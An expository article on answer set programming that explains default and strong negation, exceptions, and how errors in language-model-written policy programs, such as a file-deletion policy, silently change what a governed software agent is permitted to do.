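# Errors language models make when encoding exceptions with default and strong negation

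## Two kinds of negation, defaults and exceptions

Answer set programming (ASP) is a rule language for reasoning with incomplete information and with rules that have exceptions. A programmer writes facts and rules, and a solver such as clingo computes the sets of conclusions they support. Researchers now also use language models to translate policies, statutes or instructions into logic programs, which a solver can apply to decide what a software agent may do. Much of the interest comes from how long this translation takes by hand. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) had models translate part of Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code into a related rule logic. They cite anecdotal reports that an experienced human coder gets through only 4 or 5 pages a day.

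Many written rules hold only "normally", or "unless" something else is the case. Such exceptions are easy to mistranslate because ASP has several ways of writing them that look almost the same but lead to different conclusions. A program that uses the wrong one can still run without an error message, and its answer may permit an action that the text forbids. A model can make a silent error like this in at least four ways. It can confuse ASP's two kinds of negation, leave out the condition that switches a general rule off in unusual cases, write the general rule as an absolute one, or write an exception whose conditions never come true. Understanding why these errors change what an agent may do requires knowing how a solver gets from rules to conclusions.

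### Rules, answer sets and constraints

A rule consists of a head, the sign `:-`, which stands for "if", and a body. Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner (2026), in *Answer Set Programming*, an updated primer that goes back to a 2009 summer school, use this example:

```
connected(cagliari) :- hub(rome), link(rome, cagliari).
```

The rule `connected(X) :- hub(Y), link(Y,X).` means that an airport is connected if there is a link to it from a hub. The comma means "and", and a single statement such as `hub(rome)` is an atom. Names that begin with a capital letter are variables, so the rule covers every airport. One can think of it as shorthand for its ground instances, the copies in which constants such as `rome` replace the variables. In one instance, Cagliari is connected if Rome is a hub and there is a link from Rome to Cagliari. A fact is a rule without a body, and it holds unconditionally. The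 order of the rules does not matter, unlike in the older language Prolog.

If no rule in a program contains a negation, we can easily find the program's conclusions by starting with the facts and adding the head of every rule whose body holds, repeating until there is nothing new to add. The resulting set is the program's least model.

Default negation, written `not p`, complicates this. The condition `not p` is true when the program does not derive p (hence its other name, negation as failure). But what the program fails to derive depends on its conclusions, and its conclusions now depend on what it fails to derive. ASP gets out of the circle by guessing and checking. Take a candidate set S of atoms and rewrite the program on the assumption that S is exactly right:

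1. Delete every rule whose body contains `not p` for some p in S.
2. Delete the remaining `not p` conditions from the bodies of all other rules.

The remaining rules form the reduct of the program with respect to S. The reduct contains no default negation, so it has a least model. If that least model equals S, then S is an answer set (or stable model) of the original program.

Two rules are enough to see this at work, counting the fact as a rule. They come from Eiter and colleagues' running example:

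```
man(dilbert).
single(X) :- man(X), not husband(X).
```

The candidate {man(dilbert), single(dilbert)} does not contain `husband(dilbert)`, so step 1 deletes nothing, and step 2 shortens the second rule to `single(dilbert) :- man(dilbert).` The least model of the reduct equals the candidate, so the candidate is an answer set.

The candidate {man(dilbert), husband(dilbert)} fails the check. Step 1 deletes the second rule because `husband(dilbert)` is in the candidate. Only the fact remains, and its least model, {man(dilbert)}, lacks `husband(dilbert)`. The candidate violates neither rule, since the rule about single men does not apply if Dilbert is a husband. ASP still rejects it because every atom in an answer set needs support from a rule or fact, and `husband(dilbert)` has none. The candidate {man(dilbert)} also fails, because its reduct yields `single(dilbert)`, which the candidate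 lacks.

So the program has one answer set, in which Dilbert is single. Adding the fact `husband(dilbert)` removes that conclusion. *Controlled Natural Languages and Default Reasoning* (Gao, 2019) calls a logic nonmonotonic if new knowledge can defeat some of its conclusions. Ordinary deductive logic is monotonic, but rules with exceptions need a nonmonotonic logic.

A program can also have several answer sets, or none. If one adds the mirror-image rule `husband(X) :- man(X), not single(X).` to the two rules above, there are two answer sets, one in which Dilbert is single and one in which he is a husband. The one-line program `p :- not p.` has none: leaving p out forces p in, and putting p in removes the only reason for it. Both cases involve a loop through `not`. Without such a loop, as Eiter and colleagues explain, a program has exactly one answer set. (Strong negation, which comes next,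 adds a way to lose it, by contradiction.)

A constraint is a rule with a body but no head, and it discards every answer set in which its body holds. Eiter and colleagues use the constraint `:- edge(X,Y), red(X), red(Y).` in a graph-colouring program to discard any colouring with two adjacent red nodes. They also show that a constraint is shorthand for a loop like `p :- not p` that becomes active only if the constraint's body holds and then leaves no stable set.

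The effect of this depends on the rest of the program. Adding the constraint `:- single(dilbert).` to the version with two answer sets removes one and leaves the one in which Dilbert is a husband. Adding it to the two-rule version removes the only answer set. The solver then reports that the program has no answer set; it does not derive that Dilbert is a husband. Every other conclusion is lost too, including the fact that Dilbert is a man.

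### Default and strong negation

With `not` alone, a program cannot distinguish "p is false" from "nothing is known about p". Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, saw the inability to deal directly with incomplete information as an important limitation of logic programming at the time. They added a second negation, which they called classical negation and many later authors call strong negation. In program text, it is written as a minus sign. The literal `-p` is true only if the program contains it as a fact or derives it from a rule with `-p` as its head.

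Strong negation is technically a small addition. A solver can treat `-p` as a new atom whose name begins with a minus sign, and add a constraint that forbids `p` and `-p` in the same answer set. This constraint matters for exceptions because if a program derives both `p` and `-p` for even one object, it has no answer set, and conclusions about all other objects are lost as well.

An atom can now be in one of three states. *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that tests language models on ASP. The benchmark scores an atom as true if the answer set contains it, false if the answer set contains its strong negation, and unknown if the answer set contains neither.

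The standard illustration is a railway crossing, an example that Eiter and colleagues credit to John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. An agent should cross the rails if no train is approaching. Without the arguments for the agent and its location, the two candidate encodings are:

```
cross :- not train.
cross :- -train.
```

Under the first rule, the agent crosses if it cannot derive that a train is coming, while under the second it crosses only if it can derive that none is. The rules differ only when the agent can derive neither, in which case it crosses under the first rule but not under the second. Adding the fact `train` stops the agent from crossing under the first rule, but that doesn't help if a train is coming and the agent hasn't noticed it yet. For this reason, Eiter and colleagues prefer the second rule in critical situations. *Modeling and Reasoning in Event Calculus using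 Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (2021) uses the same example with a bus. The bus may have no signal of a train because there is no train or because the sensors are faulty, and `not train` is true in both cases.

The two negations also combine. The condition `not -train` is true if the program does not derive that the track is clear, which amounts to "there may be a train". These are all the cases:

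| In the answer set | `not train` | `-train` | `not -train` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `train` | true? no | no | yes |
| `-train` | yes | yes | no |
| neither | yes | no | yes |

When `train` is in the answer set, `not train` and `-train` fail and `not -train` holds. The bottom row causes trouble because `not train` and `not -train` are both true there.

Slota, Baláž and Leite (2014), in *On Strong and Default Negation in Logic Program Updates*, give the bottom row an action of its own. Their agent crosses if there is evidence that no train is coming, waits if there is evidence of a train, and otherwise listens:

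```
cross  :- -train.
wait   :- train.
listen :- not train, not -train.
```

They then ask what the agent should record once a train has passed. The agent has to drop the old fact and put nothing in its place, so that it goes back to listening. If it recorded `-train` instead, it would cross at the next step, possibly in front of a second train.

Strong negation is the careful choice in a rule that grants something, because the grant then needs evidence. In a rule that takes something away, the careful condition is `not -train`. For example, `stop :- not -train.` halts the agent unless it has evidence that the track is clear, while `stop :- train.` lets it continue when it doesn't know whether a train is coming. Exceptions take something away, and the standard way to write them in ASP uses the same combination of `not` and `-`.

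### Defaults and their exceptions

In *Representing Defaults*, a chapter of his textbook with Yulia Kahl, Gelfond (2014) describes a default as a statement containing a word like "normally" or "typically". We use defaults to draw conclusions from what is usual when we lack specific information, and we may have to withdraw those conclusions later.

Kahl, in *Representing Defaults*, her lecture slides on the same chapter, starts from what happens if one writes a default as an ordinary rule. Parents normally care about their children, so one might write `cares(X,Y) :- parent(X,Y).` Then it emerges that John does not care about his. The program now derives both `cares(john,sam)` and `-cares(john,sam)`, which is a contradiction. The general form that she gives for "elements of class c normally have property p" avoids this:

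```
p(X) :- c(X), not ab(d(X)), not -p(X).
```

Here `d` names the default and `ab` is the abnormality predicate, so `ab(d(X))` means that X is abnormal with respect to the default, which therefore does not apply to X. The rule has two `not` conditions because a default can fail in two ways. The condition `not -p(X)` blocks the rule if the rest of the program establishes the opposite. This prevents a contradiction in John's case, and the program concludes that John does not care about Sam and that Alice, Sam's mother, does. The condition `not ab(d(X))` lets a programmer turn off the default for some X without stating whether X has the property.

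Switching the default off and concluding nothing is a weak exception. In Kahl's example, the agent would rather not presume anything about parents who have never been seen at school. It does not assume the worst of them either. It just declines to guess. The extra rule, which she calls a cancellation axiom, is:

```
ab(d_cares(P,C)) :- not -absent(P).
```

A parent is abnormal if he or she may be absent. If the program contains `-absent(alice)`, meaning that someone has seen Alice at school, the default applies and it follows that Alice cares about Sam. If it contains `absent(alice)`, the default doesn't apply, and whether Alice cares about Sam is unknown. The same happens if the program contains nothing about Alice's attendance, because `not -absent(alice)` is then true. A separate fact `cares(alice,sam)` would still establish that Alice cares about Sam, since a weak exception doesn't contradict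 it.

A strong exception goes further and establishes the opposite of the default's conclusion. It needs a rule of the form `-p(X) :- e(X).`, where e describes the exceptional cases, and in general the cancellation axiom as well. The default already yields when the program can derive `-p(X)`, but the cancellation axiom is needed when the program cannot tell whether X is an exception. Kahl illustrates this with the default that parents care about their children and a mythical country, u, whose inhabitants do not. Jim's mother Kathy was born in Moldova, so the program concludes by default that she cares about him. Nobody knows where his father Pit was born. The program cannot derive that Pit comes from u, so it cannot derive that he does not care, and without a cancellation axiom it would conclude that he cares about Jim. The axiom `ab(d_cares(P,C)) :- not -born_in(P,u).` blocks that conclusion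 because Pit may come from u, and the program leaves open whether he cares.

This caution is needed only when the records are incomplete. If the program has a complete list of the exceptional cases, any case missing from the list is normal, and Kahl gives shorter forms. The cancellation axiom for a weak exception becomes `ab(d(X)) :- e(X).`, and for a strong exception it can be omitted. Whether a short form is correct therefore depends on whether the list is complete, which one can't tell from the rule alone.

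Defeasible logic is another family of rule languages for the same purpose, and Horner and colleagues' translations use a member of it that adds operators for obligation, prohibition and permission. It keeps exceptions out of the rule bodies. If the premises of a strict rule hold, so does its conclusion, without exception. A defeasible rule, written with the arrow `=>`, supports its conclusion unless something outweighs it. A defeater can block an opposing conclusion but cannot establish one of its own, so it resembles the weak exception. The superiority relation states which of two conflicting rules wins. As Horner and colleagues describe it, proving a conclusion requires an applicable rule for it, and every rule for the opposite must either not apply or be defeated by a superior rule that does. In the telecommunications code, for instance, a supplier must in general not close a complaint,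 but may close it if the consumer consents. Both rules apply to a complaint with consent, and ranking the consent rule above the general one lets the supplier close it. If neither rule outranks the other, neither conclusion can be proved.

### The file program

The program below is a constructed example, not written by a language model, that encodes a policy for deleting files. An agent may normally delete temporary files. It may not delete a temporary file that is on hold, meaning that someone has ordered it preserved, for example for a court case. The general permission does not extend to files whose hold status is unknown or to files that other people share.

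```
permitted(F)  :- temp(F), not ab(F), not -permitted(F).   % 1
-permitted(F) :- temp(F), held(F).                        % 2
ab(F)         :- temp(F), not -held(F).                   % 3
ab(F)         :- temp(F), shared(F).                      % 4

temp(a).  temp(b).  temp(c).  temp(d).
-held(a). held(b).  -held(c).
shared(c).
```

Rule 1 is the default, which lets the agent delete a temporary file if the file is not known to be abnormal and nothing establishes a prohibition. `ab(F)` doesn't need to name the default because there is only one. Rule 2 prohibits deleting a temporary file that is on hold. Rule 3 makes a temporary file abnormal unless the program can derive that it is not on hold. Together, rules 2 and 3 are a strong exception in its full form. Rule 4 is a weak exception because it makes shared temporary files abnormal and concludes nothing else about them. It has the short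 form, and using that form is a decision to treat the list of shared files as complete. The agent may therefore delete file a even though nothing in the program states that a is not shared.

The facts describe four temporary files, a, b, c and d. The records show that b is on hold and that a and c are not. File c is shared. There is no record of whether d is on hold.

No predicate in the program depends on its own default negation, so one can work upwards from the facts. Rule 2 applies only to b and gives `-permitted(b)`. Rule 3 applies to temporary files without a recorded `-held`. These are b, which is on hold, and d, whose hold status is unknown, so the rule gives `ab(b)` and `ab(d)`. Rule 4 gives `ab(c)`. Rule 1 cannot apply to b, c or d, which are all abnormal, but it applies to a and gives `permitted(a)`.

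The reduct confirms the result. Four rules and four files give sixteen ground instances. With the conclusions just listed as the candidate, step 1 deletes rule 1 for b, c and d, and rule 3 for a and c, whose `-held` facts are in the candidate. Step 2 removes the `not` conditions from the remaining eleven instances, so rule 1 for a becomes `permitted(a) :- temp(a).` and rule 3 for d becomes `ab(d) :- temp(d).` The least model of these instances and the eight facts is those facts plus `permitted(a)`, `-permitted(b)`, `ab(b)`, `ab(c)` and `ab(d)`. This matches the candidate, so the candidate is an answer set, and it is the only one because the program has no loop through `not`.

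| File | Recorded facts besides `temp` | Derived | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | `-held(a)` | `permitted(a)` | permitted |
| b | `held(b)` | `-permitted(b)`, `ab(b)` | prohibited |
| c | `-held(c)`, `shared(c)` | `ab(c)` | no verdict |
| d | none | `ab(d)` | no verdict |

Files c and d get the same result for different reasons. The program has all the information it needs about c, but the policy does not extend the permission to shared files. For d, the program has no fact about whether the file is held. Adding `-held(d)` makes d permitted, and adding `held(d)` makes it prohibited. File d is in the same situation as Pit, whose birthplace nobody knew.

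For file b, both `not` conditions of rule 1 fail, and either failure alone would block the permission. The condition `not -permitted(F)` is needed when a prohibition comes from another source, though it may seem redundant on these facts because every file on hold is also abnormal. If an administrator adds the fact `-permitted(a)`, rule 1 no longer applies to a, and a becomes prohibited. Without the condition, the program would derive both `permitted(a)` and `-permitted(a)` and have no answer set, so it would give no result for any of the four files.

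An agent that acts only on derived permissions will leave b, c and d alone, whether a file is prohibited or has no verdict. The two cases differ once someone adds a second source of permission, such as a rule that lets the agent delete any temporary file whose owner has agreed. If the owner of c agrees, the program derives `permitted(c)` without conflict. If the owner of b agrees, the new permission conflicts with rule 2, and the program is left with no answer set.

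## How an agent's permissions are read from a program

A solver only computes sets of atoms. Ordinary code around it, called the wrapper, adds the facts of the case to the program, runs the solver, looks for certain atoms in the output, and then lets the agent act or stops it. For the file program, those atoms are `permitted(F)` and `-permitted(F)`. Deleting a file is permitted if the answer set contains the first and prohibited if it contains the second. If it contains neither, there is no verdict. An answer set can't contain both.

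In clingo, the directive `#show permitted/1.` prints the permissions and hides everything else, including `-permitted(b)`. A wrapper that reads this output can't distinguish a prohibited file from one with no verdict.

### Deny by default and allow by default

A wrapper also needs a policy of its own for actions with no verdict. Under deny by default, the agent acts only if the program derives a permission. Under allow by default, it acts unless the program derives a prohibition. Written as ASP rules, the two policies are:

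```
delete(F) :- temp(F), permitted(F).        % deny by default
delete(F) :- temp(F), not -permitted(F).   % allow by default
```

The file program has one answer set, and these rules read it differently:

| File | Verdict | Deny by default | Allow by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | permitted | deletes | deletes |
| b | prohibited | keeps | keeps |
| c | no verdict | keeps | deletes |
| d | no verdict | keeps | deletes |

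The agent therefore deletes one file or three, and the three include a file that other people share and one that may be under a court order. The extra deletions come from the agent's default, not from an error in the program. Rules 3 and 4 prevent the program from deriving permission to delete c and d, but an agent that allows by default doesn't need permission. It would delete a, c and d even without rules 1, 3 and 4, because only rule 2 derives prohibitions.

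Current systems for controlling language-model agents differ on whether to allow an action that no rule covers. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) uses a policy language with an explicit setting for the default, and its basic example denies whatever the policy does not explicitly permit. The decision engine in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) checks how information flows through an agent system and returns "Allow" if no policy rule matches. *ActGov* (2026) combines the two defaults. It gives each task a baseline set of permitted tools, denies any tool call outside that set, and allows calls within it unless they violate a security rule.

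A wrapper can also prompt for input. The permission function in *Agentao* (2026), for example, can allow, deny or prompt. Prompting seems a natural response when the program gives no verdict, but the useful question depends on the file. For d, someone needs to look up whether the file is on hold, while for c there is nothing to look up, and someone has to decide whether the agent may delete a shared file.

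### Levels of compliance in AOPL

Gelfond and Lobo made a similar distinction in the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language (AOPL), which they introduced in 2008 for agents acting in a changing environment. An AOPL policy contains strict statements, such as "not permitted(e) if cond", and defeasible ones that begin with "normally". It can also state obligations, and preferences between defeasible statements. A translation into ASP defines what these statements mean. Inclezan (2023) explains in *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies* that a defeasible permission becomes a default of the same form as rule 1 in the file program, and a strict prohibition becomes an ordinary rule like rule 2.

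Let lp(P,σ) be the translation of policy P together with the facts of state σ, and let ⊨ mean that a literal belongs to every answer set of a program. An action A may bundle several elementary actions e. Inclezan restates Gelfond and Lobo's definitions as follows:

- A is strongly compliant if lp(P,σ) ⊨ permitted(e) for every e in A.
- A is weakly compliant if lp(P,σ) ⊭ ¬permitted(e) for every e in A.
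- A is non-compliant if lp(P,σ) ⊨ ¬permitted(e) for every e in A.

Strong compliance uses no negation because it requires the program to derive a permission. Non-compliance uses strong negation. Weak compliance uses both default and strong negation because it requires that the program not derive a strongly negated atom. For a single answer set, this test is `not -permitted(e)`. An agent that denies by default therefore carries out only strongly compliant actions, while one that allows by default carries out all weakly compliant actions.

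The term "weakly compliant" has shifted in later work. By the definition above, every strongly compliant action is also weakly compliant, as Inclezan proves. Meyer and Inclezan (2021), in *APIA*, had used the term only for actions on which the policy is unclear. Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, call those actions underspecified, which avoids the confusion. Applied to the file program, the terms give:

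| Level | Test on a single answer set | Files |
|---|---|---|
| strongly compliant | `permitted(F)` | a |
| weakly compliant | `not -permitted(F)` | a, c, d |
| underspecified | `not permitted(F), not -permitted(F)` | c, d |
| non-compliant | `-permitted(F)` | b |

File d only loosely fits AOPL's notion of underspecification, which comes from missing or inapplicable rules, as with file c. File d has no verdict because its hold status is unknown. This cannot happen in AOPL, where states are complete, meaning that every property of the environment is either true or false. Inclezan leaves incomplete information about the state to future work.

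Actions can also be bundled, as when one command deletes both a and b. If only b is prohibited, the command is not weakly compliant, but it is not non-compliant either, because that would require both deletions to be prohibited. Under Meyer and Inclezan's definition, however, a single prohibited part makes the whole action non-compliant. A wrapper that blocks only non-compliant actions would therefore run the command under the first definition and block it under theirs.

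Meyer and Inclezan turn the levels into settings for an agent. In "paranoid" mode it accepts only strongly compliant actions (deny by default), and in "subordinate" mode it also accepts unclear ones (allow by default). In one example, an agent named Alice wants to greet Bob. The policy permits this if he is not busy, or if he is busy and she has knocked. On her way she notices that he has started working. No rule covers greeting a busy person without knocking, so in paranoid mode she makes a new plan that includes a knock. By the definition of subordinate mode, she could greet him without knocking.

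In the "Safe" mode of *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Glaze and Inclezan, 2025), the agent prefers explicitly permitted actions and cannot take non-compliant ones. Despite its name, the mode is not deny by default, because the agent may still take underspecified actions if they help it reach its goal. Some programs also let an agent violate a prohibition. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) attaches a penalty to each violation and has the solver look for the schedule with the lowest total penalty. In its hospital example, the policy does not permit understaffed shifts, but the program may assign one nurse to a shift that needs three, with a penalty of seven points.

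### Several answer sets, or none

So far the wrapper has had one answer set to read. A second default can change that. Suppose that someone adds a rule that the agent may normally not delete recent files, and that file a is recent (a constructed alteration):

```
-permitted(F) :- temp(F), recent(F), not permitted(F).   % 5
recent(a).
```

Rule 5 needs no abnormality condition because this default has no weak exceptions. Rules 1 and 5 now block each other for file a. The program has two answer sets, which differ only in that one contains `permitted(a)` and the other contains `-permitted(a)`. Unless told otherwise, clingo stops after the first answer set it finds. Which one it finds first depends on how the solver searches, not on the policy, so a wrapper that reads only this output makes an arbitrary choice about a.

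Inclezan calls an action ambiguous if it is permitted in some answer sets and prohibited in the others, and underspecified if no answer set contains either conclusion. Stating which default takes priority resolves the ambiguity. In AOPL, preferring one default over another makes the other abnormal whenever the preferred default's condition holds. Here, the rule `ab(F) :- recent(F).` gives rule 5 priority over rule 1 and leaves one answer set, in which a is prohibited. Tummala and Inclezan assume that a policy has exactly one answer set in every state, and regard multiple answer sets as a likely flaw in the policy.

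Until someone repairs the policy, the wrapper has to combine the answer sets. It can accept only conclusions that hold in all of them (clingo's "cautious" option) or any conclusion that holds in at least one ("brave"). The definitions of compliance allow both approaches. "Does not entail ¬permitted(a)" usually means that the prohibition is missing from at least one answer set, which makes deleting a weakly compliant. Tummala and Inclezan take it to mean that the prohibition is missing from all of them, and under that reading the deletion fits none of their categories.

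A program may also have no answer set, which can result from translating a policy's wording faithfully. Inclezan's example, from Gelfond and Lobo, states that a military officer is not allowed to command a mission they authorized, but a colonel is. Both statements sound strict, but if a translator makes them both strict rules, the program is contradictory for any colonel who has authorized a mission. Gelfond and Lobo avoided this by assuming that both statements were defeasible and giving the second priority.

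When there is no answer set, the wrapper determines whether every action is blocked or allowed, often in a way that its programmer did not intend. If the wrapper searches the output for `permitted(F)`, it finds nothing, so the agent deletes nothing. If it searches for `-permitted(F)`, it also finds nothing, so the agent deletes all four files, including b, which is on hold. If it loops over a list of answer sets to check that every one contains `permitted(b)`, the check can succeed because a statement about every member of an empty list is true, both in logic and in Python's `all` function.

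These are the results for the two cases:

| The agent deletes F if | Two answer sets: file a | No answer set: every file |
|---|---|---|
| every answer set contains `permitted(F)` | keeps | deletes |
| at least one contains `permitted(F)` | deletes | keeps |
| not every answer set contains `-permitted(F)` | deletes | keeps |
| no answer set contains `-permitted(F)` | keeps | deletes |

With two answer sets, the agent keeps file a under the first test because only one of them contains `permitted(a)`, and under the last test because the other contains `-permitted(a)`. These two tests are therefore careful when answer sets conflict, but both allow every action when there are no answer sets. A wrapper should check that an answer set exists before it applies any of these tests. Access-control standards distinguish such cases for a similar reason. In a draft specification from the standards body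 OASIS, a decision can be "Permit", "Deny", "NotApplicable" or "Indeterminate", so the absence of an applicable rule can be distinguished from a failed evaluation.

### Policy-as-Logic

*Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) describes an IBM pipeline that combines these steps. Claude Opus 4.7 reads a policy once and writes an ASP program and a schema listing the facts the program needs. For each query, a smaller model fills in the schema without seeing the policy. Fixed code turns the completed schema into atoms, clingo computes the answer sets, and fixed code converts them into a decision. The prompt for writing the program calls for every rule, exception and edge case, and recommends default negation where the policy implies a default outcome. It does not mention strong negation.

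Nair and colleagues tested four smaller models, with between 8 and 120 billion parameters, on four kinds of policy. For comparison, they also gave the same models the full policy in the prompt and asked for the decision directly. The ranges below cover all four models:

| Domain | Queries | Correct with Policy-as-Logic | Correct with the policy in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees | 300 | 61–100% | 1–38% |
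| Income tax | 300 | 31% | 0–10% |
| Basketball (NBA) transactions | 216 | 36–50% | 12–39% |
| Workplace conduct | 300 | 93–97% | 95–96% |

The gain is largest for airline fees, where only the smallest model scored below 94%. There is no consistent gain for workplace conduct, where the rules are simple and the hard part is judging whether a message breaks them. Of the 300 airline queries, 94 had two or three answer sets, because the policy leaves open which bag travels free. Nair and colleagues added an instruction to choose the cheapest assignment. That is a sensible way to settle a fee, but there is no equally obvious way to settle a conflict over whether an agent may delete a file.

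Nair and colleagues acknowledge that the translation does not guarantee complete coverage of a policy and that some of their programs have known gaps, which they do not list. The tax results may show the effect of such a gap. All four models scored 31% overall, and all four scored the same at each of three difficulty levels (58%, 28% and 7%). If misread queries were the main cause of the errors, the smallest model should do worse than the largest. The identical scores are more likely to come from something the models share, such as the program, the schema or the conversion code. This is an inference, because Nair and colleagues do not trace the cause.

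A mistake in extracting facts affects one query at a time. In one airline case, the smallest model recorded a flight from Wuhan to Portland as a domestic route, and the solver returned $2,249 instead of $2,314. A mistake in the program affects every query whose facts match the faulty rule. If the file program lacked rule 4, for example, every shared temporary file recorded as not on hold would become permitted. Running the program again would give the same wrong answer, so consistent answers are weak evidence of a correct program. When Nair and colleagues reworded the tax queries, accuracy stayed close to its original level, at 24 to 29%, so most answers were still wrong. Because the program is written only once, a single repair corrects all the affected cases.

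### Silent errors

An error of this kind is silent if nothing in the solver's output reveals it. To make this precise, let P be a program that encodes the policy correctly and Q the program that a model wrote. Where a program has several answer sets, count an action as permitted or prohibited only if all of them agree, and as having no verdict otherwise. Q contains a silent error if there is a set of facts, describing a case that the policy covers, for which both of these conditions hold:

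1. The solver accepts Q with these facts and finds at least one answer set.
2. For at least one action, Q and P give different verdicts on these facts.

The first condition excludes syntax errors, which the solver reports, and contradictions that leave no answer set. The second excludes differences in wording that never affect a verdict. The definition doesn't cover wrong facts from an extraction model, since both programs receive the same facts. It also depends on readers agreeing about what the policy means. Two careful readers who would write different versions of P may disagree about whether Q is wrong.

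A changed verdict does not always change what the agent does. Without rule 4, file c goes from no verdict to permitted. An agent that denies by default now deletes it, while one that allows by default would have deleted it anyway. Without rule 2, file b goes from prohibited to no verdict, because rule 3 still makes it abnormal. An agent that denies by default still leaves b alone, so a tester who watches only its deletions will not notice that the prohibition is gone. If someone later runs the same program under allow by default, the agent will delete b, which is on hold.

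## Confusing default negation with strong negation

A missing minus sign or `not` rarely stops an ASP program from running. The solver accepts `held(F)`, `-held(F)`, `not held(F)` and `not -held(F)` as conditions, and each holds in different cases. Rule 3 of the file program uses `not -held(F)`, so a temporary file is abnormal unless the program can derive that it is not on hold. The changes below are constructed examples.

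The most tempting mistake is to leave out both negations:

```
ab(F) :- temp(F), held(F).   % 3, without its negations
```

This looks like a faithful translation of "the permission does not extend to files on hold", and it would be correct if the list of holds were complete. Nothing changes for a, b and c, whose hold status is on record. File d has no recorded hold status, so it is no longer abnormal. No rule prohibits deleting it, so rule 1 applies and the program derives `permitted(d)`. An agent that denies by default will now delete a file that may be under a court order.

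A model can also drop just one of the two negations. These are the verdicts for all four conditions:

| Condition in rule 3 | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `not -held(F)` (correct) | permitted | prohibited | no verdict | no verdict |
| `held(F)` | permitted | prohibited | no verdict | permitted |
| `not held(F)` | no verdict | prohibited | no verdict | no verdict |
| `-held(F)` | no verdict | prohibited | no verdict | permitted |

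With `not held(F)`, the agent has no permission to delete anything, and someone will probably notice that it has stopped working. The version in the last row reverses the exception. File a loses its permission because it is recorded as free, and d gains permission because nothing is recorded about its status. This error is harder to catch because an agent that denies by default still deletes exactly one file, so a test that only counts deletions would pass. File b stays prohibited throughout because of rule 2. If rule 2 were also missing, the last two versions would permit the agent to delete b, the one file that is certainly on hold.

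Swaps in the other rules have different effects. If rule 2 uses `not -held(F)` instead of `held(F)`, d goes from no verdict to prohibited. If rule 1 uses `-ab(F)` instead of `not ab(F)`, it requires a negative fact that nobody states, so a loses its permission. Dropping the minus sign from `not -permitted(F)` in rule 1 creates the loop `p :- not p` for file a, which leaves the program with no answer set. This last error would go unnoticed if the records contained only b, c and d. All three are abnormal, so the faulty rule would never apply, and the program would give correct verdicts until an ordinary file was added.

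### Which way a swap moves permissions

In the railway example, `not train` was true whenever `-train` was, and also when nothing was known about the train. In general, `not p` is a wider condition than `-p`, and `not -p` is wider than `p`. Replacing a narrow condition with its wider counterpart makes a rule also apply when nothing is known about `p`, and the reverse replacement stops the rule from applying in those cases.

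Whether the agent gains or loses permissions then depends on what the rule does:

| Swap | In a rule that grants permission | In an exception or prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| `-p` becomes `not p`, or `p` becomes `not -p` | more permissions | fewer permissions |
| `not p` becomes `-p`, or `not -p` becomes `p` | fewer permissions | more permissions |

To see the left column at work, replace rule 1 with a rule that names its conditions directly:

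```
permitted(F) :- temp(F), -held(F), not shared(F).
```

This permits the agent to delete a and nothing else. With `not held(F)` in place of `-held(F)`, it permits a and d.

For the right column, keep the original program and suppose that the policy also withholds permission from files that are not backed up. There are two ways to write this:

```
ab(F) :- temp(F), -backed_up(F).
ab(F) :- temp(F), not backed_up(F).
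```

If there is no backup record for file a, the version with strong negation leaves the file permitted, while the version with default negation makes it abnormal.

Exceptions can have exceptions of their own, and then the direction is harder to see. Suppose that a shared file stops being abnormal once the people who share it have released it, and that a file counts as released if nobody disputes this:

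```
ab(F)       :- temp(F), shared(F), not released(F).   % replaces rule 4
released(F) :- shared(F), -disputed(F).
```

Changing `-disputed(F)` to `not disputed(F)` releases file c, which has no record of a dispute. The file is then no longer abnormal, so the agent may delete it. The wider condition adds a permission because its effect is reversed twice, at `not released(F)` and again at `not ab(F)`. In general, the result depends on the number of `not` conditions between the changed rule and the permission. An even number gives the left column of the table, and an odd number gives the right. A prohibition counts as odd because rule 1 yields to it through the condition `not -permitted(F)`.

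This method assumes that the program has no loop through `not`, that the change causes no contradiction, and that every route from the condition to the permission gives the same column. It doesn't cover swaps that reverse the condition's meaning, such as replacing `not -held(F)` with `-held(F)`, which took a permission from `a` and gave one to `d`.

### Closing rules

A closing rule has the form `-p :- not p`. It makes p false whenever the program cannot derive it, which is known as the closed-world assumption for p. Closing rules are useful because they let a programmer treat one list as complete and leave others open. A model might add one to the file program because the policy ends with a phrase like "all other deletions are prohibited":

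```
-permitted(F) :- temp(F), not permitted(F).   % closing rule
```

Files b, c and d are abnormal, so rule 1 cannot permit them, and the closing rule prohibits all three. For file a, rule 1 and the closing rule block each other, just as rule 1 and the rule about recent files did, so there are two answer sets:

| File | Original program | One answer set | Other answer set |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | permitted | permitted | prohibited |
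| b | prohibited | prohibited | prohibited |
| c | no verdict | prohibited | prohibited |
| d | no verdict | prohibited | prohibited |

The rule was meant to settle every open case, but whether the agent deletes a, the only file it could delete, now depends on how the wrapper combines answer sets. The verdicts on c and d matter most under allow by default, where the agent used to delete both files and now keeps them.

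There are several ways to avoid the conflict over a. One could remove `not -permitted(F)` from rule 1, which leaves a single answer set with a permitted, but then an administrator could no longer prohibit a without causing a contradiction. One could instead close the policy with `-permitted(F) :- temp(F), ab(F).`, which still allows such a prohibition. It fails if another rule grants permission for an abnormal file, for instance because the owner of c has agreed. A new predicate avoids both problems:

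```
refused(F) :- temp(F), not permitted(F).
```

`refused` implements deny by default inside the program instead of in the wrapper. It holds for b, c and d, and if the program later derives a permission for c, it no longer holds for c. No other rule depends on `refused`, so it can't interfere with rule 1.

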